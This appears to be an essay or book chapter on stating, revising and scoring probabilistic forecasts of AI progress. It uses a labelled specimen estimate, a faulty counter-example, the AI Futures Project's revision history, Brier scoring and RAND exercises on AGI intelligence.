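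*There is an 85% chance that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by December 31, 2028 (highly likely). Malware counts as AI-powered if it relies on an AI model while the attack is under way. A reviewer from outside the NCSC, with access to its incident records, will publish a ruling by March 31, 2029.*

Britain and its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) were less precise in their joint statement on AI and cyber security, issued on June 22, 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), they warned that advanced models were likely to increase the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months, and noted that AI was already making intrusions more efficient. Martin quotes their warning that "The timeline is not years, it is months." This may have been the right message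 for company directors who were putting off security work. As a forecast, it gives no probability and doesn't define the event, and "months" could mean two or twenty.

The American intelligence community's main public statement of the year was the Annual Threat Assessment, which the agencies present to Congress. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) announced it on March 18. The assessment covers AI alongside wars, terrorism and many other threats to the United States. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) calls AI a "major subtheme" and says that the assessment discusses its use in combat and its importance for economic competition, but not its use for disinformation.

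Press coverage exaggerated this assessment too. The Defense Post's headline was *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*, although AI was a subtheme of the assessment. The article quotes the assessment as calling AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" that could reshape warfare, intelligence and geopolitics. Most people who follow the field would agree with that description, but it gives officials no date to plan for and can't be proven wrong until the century ends.

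## Writing, revising and scoring a complete estimate

The British cyber assessments did not specify when "to 2027" ended, how well founded each judgment was or whether the probabilities allowed for surprises. An estimate can specify all three on one page. In the sample estimate below, a fictional technology office forecasts AI that outperforms professionals in twenty office occupations. The main probabilities come from the running example, and the other figures are invented.

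### A specimen estimate

---

**ILLUSTRATION ONLY. NOT A REAL FORECAST.**

**When will AI outperform professionals in twenty office occupations?**

Technology office, December 31, 2026. This is our first estimate of this event.

**Key judgments.** An AI system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in all twenty occupations is very unlikely to be on sale by the end of 2027 (8%) and unlikely to be on sale by the end of 2028 (31%). There is a roughly even chance (50%) that one will be on sale by the end of 2029. If work starts now, safeguards that take three years to build have an even chance of being ready before such a system goes on sale.

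| Deadline | Technology office | Labor office (dissents) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 8% (very unlikely) | Less than 1% |
| End of 2028 | 31% (unlikely) | 4% (almost no chance) |
| End of 2029 | 50% (roughly even chance) | 11% (very unlikely) |
| End of 2031 | 74% (likely) | 28% (unlikely) |
| End of 2036 | 93% (very likely) | 61% (likely) |

*Assumes no halt to frontier training. The terms are those of ICD 203.*

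The forecast event occurs if an AI system for sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each of the twenty occupations in the annex, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Five outside examiners, already under contract, will test the leading systems every December and rule by the following March 31 on whether the event has occurred.

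**Confidence.** We have low confidence in these judgments. We have good evidence of how AI performs on short, well-defined tasks but little on whole jobs, and AI companies control most of the evidence on research speed. Informed people with the same evidence could put the figure for the end of 2029 anywhere from 10% to 75%. We expect our own figure to move by about ten percentage points over the next year.

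**Assumptions.** We assume that no government or group of companies will halt the training of frontier models for more than six months. We see a 15% chance of such a halt by the end of 2029, and allowing for it would lower the 50% figure to 44%. We also assume that computing power for training will keep growing at about its present rate. If growth stopped at the end of 2027, the 50% figure would fall to about 35%.

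**Dissent.** The labor office puts the chance by the end of 2029 at 11%. It agrees that AI is speeding up AI research, but expects other occupations to take much longer because many of them depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. We think faster research will produce ways around this.

**Indicators.**

| Development | Chance we give it | Our 2029 figure if it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
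| By June 30, 2027, AI meets the examiners' standard in at least three of five trial occupations | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| By June 30, 2027, an outside assessor reports that a second leading company's models are improving at least twice as fast as before AI contributed | 60% | 56% | 41% |
| By June 30, 2028, a company sells AI for one of the twenty occupations and accepts liability for its errors | 20% | 70% | 45% |

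Success in the trial occupations would move the labor office's 2029 figure from 11% to 27%, and failure would move it to 7%.

---

### The drafting choices

The key judgments describe the event in plain words because few officials would read the full test to the end. The last judgment gives the consequence for planning but does not recommend building the safeguards, which keeps the office out of policy. The 8% chance has its own sentence, with the number first, because many readers take "very unlikely" to mean "never".

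Like many AI forecasters, the office assumes no halt when it gives the event a 50% chance by the end of 2029. It also estimates a 15% chance of a halt, in which case the event's chance falls to 10%. The overall chance is therefore 0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 10%, or 44%. An official who expects a halt can redo the sum with a different probability of one.

The labor office's probabilities are in the same table as the main ones, so nobody can copy the forecast and accidentally leave out the dissent. The two offices disagree about whether progress in research will carry over to other work. The trial occupations test this directly, so the drafters chose them as the first indicator.

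The possible forecasts in each row of indicators, weighted by probability, must average to the present forecast. For the outside assessment, 0.6 × 56% + 0.4 × 41% is 50%. If an office finds that every likely result would raise its figure, it should raise the figure now. The third row is lopsided because the office does not expect any company to accept liability so soon. The forecast moves by twenty points if a company does, but by only five otherwise.

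The page includes the line about a first estimate because ODNI asks analysts to say when they are covering a topic for the first time. It leaves out the most likely year and the mean because either could become the headline. A chart of the cumulative probability would fit well on a second page.

### The same page done badly

A hurried office with the same evidence might have written this instead.

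*When will transformative AI arrive?*

*We judge with moderate confidence that transformative AI will likely arrive around 2028, and it could come as early as next year. Leading AI companies report that AI is dramatically accelerating their research. A capability index, an outside review and a survey of experts all support this view. AI will almost certainly continue to improve. Most agencies agree with this assessment, although some analysts believe that progress may be slower. Barring unforeseen developments, we do not expect to change our judgment. We will continue to monitor the situation closely.*

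| Faulty wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Transformative AI" | There is no test and no judge, so nobody could rule on whether it had arrived |
| "With moderate confidence … will likely" | Confidence and likelihood are in the same sentence |
| "Likely … around 2028" | The most likely year has become the expected date. The office gives 2028 alone less than a one-in-four chance, and arrival by the end of that year is "unlikely" |
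| "Could come as early as next year" | Almost anything could happen, and the reader needs the 8% |
| "Leading AI companies report" | The companies have an interest in the answer, and the office gives no warning of it |
| "A capability index, an outside review and a survey" | This may be one source counted three times, if the reviewers used the index and the experts read the review |
| "Almost certainly continue to improve" | This is true but too obvious to help anyone |
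| "Most agencies agree" | The reader cannot tell which agencies examined the evidence |
| "Some analysts believe … may be slower" | The dissent has no name, probability or reason |
| "Barring unforeseen developments" | This would excuse any error |
| "Continue to monitor" | The office names nothing to watch for |

The faulty page also leaves out whether the judgment has changed since the last edition. It is shorter and smoother than the specimen, and a busy official might well prefer it.

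Published forecasts can have some of the same faults. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examined one of them. Anthropic's prediction had a date, but its probability was unclear. Some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", implied a chance above 50%, and others did not. The post also warned that outsiders might be slow to learn whether the prediction had come true if companies kept their most powerful systems to themselves. The post's own forecast was that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer inside the company a full working day, which is easier to check.

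### Explaining a change

ICD 203 requires analysts to say how a major judgment compares with earlier published ones and how "new information or different reasoning" led to it. The explanation can be short, but ODNI tells analysts to avoid boilerplate. Regularly published products must note changes but need not say when nothing has changed. An AI estimate should say so anyway, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether analysts re-examined an unchanged figure or forgot about it.

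Suppose the first two indicators in the specimen both turn out positive. The office's note might read as follows.

*July 15, 2027. We have raised the chance that the event will have happened by the end of 2029 from 50% to 64%, and by the end of 2028 from 31% to 44%. The event and the assumptions are the same as in December. The reason is new information: AI met the standard in four of the five trial occupations, and an outside assessor found that a second company's models are improving more than twice as fast as before. On their own, these results would have moved our 2029 figure to 60% and 56%.*

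If the two results were independent, they would raise the probability from 50% to 66%. The first multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the second by about 1.27, which turns even odds into 1.9 to 1. The office chose 64% because it thought the results partly reflected the same advance.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project's repeated public revisions to its forecasts show how hard it is to follow the rule on change. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the project also calls TED-AI. The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) are earlier milestones, at which a company could do without its human programmers and its human researchers, respectively.

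| Date | Forecast | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: two models, with an allowance for their being wrong |
| July 2025 | Lifland moves to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo moves to the end of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
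| November 2025 | Kokotajlo moves to 2030, Lifland to 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo moves to December 2030, Lifland stays at about 2035 | Kokotajlo: none listed. Lifland: the new model's output, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. AGI about 1.5 years sooner | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and impressive new models |
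| August 2026 | Automated Coder: Kokotajlo to November 2027, Lifland to January 2030 | New methods based on programmers' speed and company revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR: Kokotajlo from a 50% chance before 2029 to likely in 2027, and the other authors also say likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Even the starting point was partly out of date, since Kokotajlo's median had already moved past 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, the team kept the scenario centered on 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". The co-author suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Saying so beside the title would have met the ICD 203 standard and might have prevented much of the later confusion.

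AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the new model behind the changes that winter. The new model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. The project identified this as a change in its reasoning.

The April 2026 note comes closest to meeting the standards in ICD 203, because the AI Futures Project separated new data from new reasoning. METR had updated its measure of task length and tested more models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for that length from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered, from three years to one, the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. But readers could not tell how much each change contributed to the shift in the forecast. If most of it came from the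 lower requirement, it depended mainly on Kokotajlo's impression of a single model.

In August, Lifland and colleagues changed the question they were forecasting. They acknowledged that they had never been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their background material implied that the forecasts did, but some of the team had assumed the opposite. From then on, their forecasts were conditional on AI advancing as fast as was technically feasible. Excluding slowdowns makes a forecast earlier even without new evidence, so some of the shift since April may come from the new condition. To avoid this problem, an office that changes its question should first publish what its old judgment would have been under the new question, and then revise it.

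The August post also lets readers check one of the methods. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The post also derives a doubling time of 3.6 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Using that figure in the same calculation gives November 2027.

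Lifland and colleagues gave 10%, 50% and 90% dates for each author, which showed where the authors disagreed. Their 10% dates for the Automated Coder were all between January and June 2027, but Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070. An official preparing for an early arrival could therefore have ignored most of this disagreement.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods, and the authors wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident". All three methods depended on inputs he had guessed, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The authors said they might have been biased without realizing it.

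Less than three months later, METR's report surprised them. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report. They compared the old and new forecasts for the same event, named the evidence that had influenced them most and warned that they might have made errors in their haste. They also looked for flaws in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

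Much of this revision depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. If AI caused half of the increase, the figure would be 1.45. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that the public version leaves out the supporting evidence.

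One method kept only the model runs that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for an SAR. It relied on fewer than one in 25 runs of a model that had just failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and most of those support the new forecast without the model.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast later three times in a row and then earlier three times. Of the five pairs of consecutive revisions, four continued in the same direction, which suggests that he may have reacted too slowly each time. The evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce at least four out of five 19% of the time. An official who followed every revision would have relaxed during 2025 and hurried during 2026, although the forecast ended close to where it began.

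### Scoring one forecast

For *N* forecasts, the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and Σ means adding up the results for all the forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The specimen gives the event an 8% chance by the end of 2027. That forecast scores (0.08 − 1)², or 0.8464, if the event happens by then, and (0.08 − 0)², or 0.0064, if it does not. If the office had written only "very unlikely", which ICD 203 defines as 5–20%, a scorer would probably use the midpoint, 12.5%.

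| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8464 | 0.0064 |
| "Very unlikely" read as 12.5% | 0.7656 | 0.0156 |
| "Very unlikely" read as 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| "Very unlikely" read as 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 |

If the right probability is 8%, a forecast of 8% scores 0.0736 on average and the word, scored at its midpoint of 12.5%, averages 0.0756, so using the word makes the score only slightly worse. The greater danger is that the author can decide afterwards what the word meant, claiming 20% if the event happened and 5% if it didn't. An office that uses words should therefore fix the number for each one before any outcome is known.

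The same formula can score every row of the deadline table. If the event happens in mid-2029, the technology office's five forecasts have an average score of 0.085 and the labor office's have 0.293. If it has not happened by the end of 2036, the averages are 0.353 and 0.093. A single arrival date settles every row, so the rows are not five separate tests. That date also can't show whether either office is calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated office will see 8% of its 8% forecasts come true, and checking that rate takes many events.

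### Nearer questions that can build a record

Small probabilities take the most questions to check. An office that wants to know whether the events it calls 8% likely happen 8% or 16% of the time would need, on average, about 100 independent questions before the evidence favored the correct figure by twenty to one. If it asks 25 such questions a quarter, it could have an answer within a year, or later if many of the outcomes are correlated.

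Each question needs a near deadline and someone who can settle it. The questions below, with a deadline of June 30, 2027, could be a start.

| Question | Who settles it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Will METR report a model that completes tasks at least twice as long as its record at the end of 2026, with 80% success? | METR | Growth in coding ability |
| Will the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by at least 10 points from the end of 2026? | Epoch AI | Whether progress is beating its trend |
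| Will the leading AI developer's annualized revenue reach 2.5 times its level at the end of 2026? | A named accountant, from company statements | Paid use of AI |
| Will the combined capital spending of four named cloud companies fall from one quarter to the next? | Company accounts | A possible plateau |
| Will AI meet the examiners' standard in at least three of five trial occupations? | The examiners | The dispute with the labor office |
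| Will a leading company suspend training of its most capable model for more than 30 days? | Three named outsiders | The assumption of no halt |

The office should also record what a simple trend would predict, because a forecaster who does no better than the trend has shown little skill. In August, Lifland and colleagues put growth in the index at 15 points a year, or 7.5 in six months, so extending the trend gives an answer of "no" to the second question.

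Benchmark questions are not enough on their own. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work can expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to arrive late. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. The trial occupations might settle that disagreement, but benchmark questions cannot.

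The office should fix the weight of each question before the results come in. Nobody had agreed in advance which measures mattered most in grading *AI 2027*, so both sides of the dispute over its score could cite real figures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. That figure averaged categories; across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that benchmarks and data center construction accounted for much of the 65%, while the speed-up of AI research, arguably the most important measure, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the graders replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

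Some questions should be conditional, since the estimate depends on links between events. An office could follow METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), in which forecasters gave the chance of a more than threefold acceleration if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Scorers have to drop a conditional question if its condition is not met, so an office needs more conditional questions than ordinary ones.

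AI can now provide a cheap second opinion on a forecast. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, which would take a team of superforecasters weeks and cost thousands of dollars. It is still uncertain how well these systems handle conditional questions. An office could put its whole set of questions to several of them every month and investigate wherever its own figures differ widely from theirs.

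A record also helps readers adjust for a forecaster who is consistently wrong in one direction. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Someone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done fairly well.

### Joining forecasts to analytic practice

American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for a decade, but *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that they struggled to bring crowdsourced forecasts into their written products. In a book from the National Academies, the psychologist Barbara Mellers argues that the agencies will be unable to judge whether new tools and training work unless they measure accuracy numerically.

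The research organization RAND published advice on the problem in May 2026. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding forecasting to analysts' existing methods without replacing any of them. Those methods, called structured analytic techniques, are set procedures for testing one's reasoning, such as scenario planning, in which analysts work through several possible futures, and red team analysis, in which colleagues argue from an opponent's side. According to RAND, forecasting contributes well-designed questions and a clearer expression of uncertainty.

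This is sensible, partly because analysts are more likely to accept an addition than a replacement. The two kinds of method also make up for each other's weaknesses. A scenario such as *AI 2027* shows how one development might lead to another, but readers may mistake it for a prediction. A list of probabilities avoids that mistake but does not explain why anything would happen. An office could write three scenarios for the specimen's event, give each a probability and name a dated question whose answer would distinguish it from the others. A red team could then make the labor office's case as strongly as possible.

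To choose questions, analysts using the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* break a broad issue into its main uncertainties and then into questions that forecasters can answer. The initiative also worked with Metaculus on *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a five-step method that brings together subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. The method favors drivers of change that are both important to the policy and uncertain. That standard excludes "Will AI improve next year?", because the answer is not in doubt, and a question about the score on an obscure benchmark, because no decision depends on it.

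### How people used intelligence reports about AGI

RAND has also rehearsed what happens when intelligence about AGI reaches decision makers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called "Two Moonshots", in which participants advised the President in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company was asking for government support because it had crossed a threshold it said was AGI.

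The participants found they had to judge technical claims before they could use either report. The Chinese program's deadline implied that AGI was possible within a year, and the American company had chosen its own threshold. The participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself and to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. RAND's Rich Girven lists credible technical verification among the themes common to the six runs.

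The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which depended on how each defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage favored an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

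A page like the specimen would have answered some of their questions. It would have defined AGI and given separate probabilities that China had approved the program, would spend the money and would succeed within 12 months. With invented figures of 90%, 70% and 5%, each assuming the step before, the chance of a Chinese AGI within the year is about 3%. Someone who finds even a 3% chance of losing the race intolerable might not be persuaded, but the disagreement would then be about values rather than what the report meant.

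The exercises cannot show whether better wording leads to better decisions. RAND designed them to explore how people respond to a crisis, and the published summary does not compare different versions of the intelligence. The series has grown to 52 runs of nine scenarios, and each run lasts about two hours, so adding a comparison would take little extra effort. Half of the groups could receive a page like the faulty one, and the rest could receive one like the specimen. Observers could record how long each group argued about what the forecast meant, and whether its members finished with the same probability in mind.
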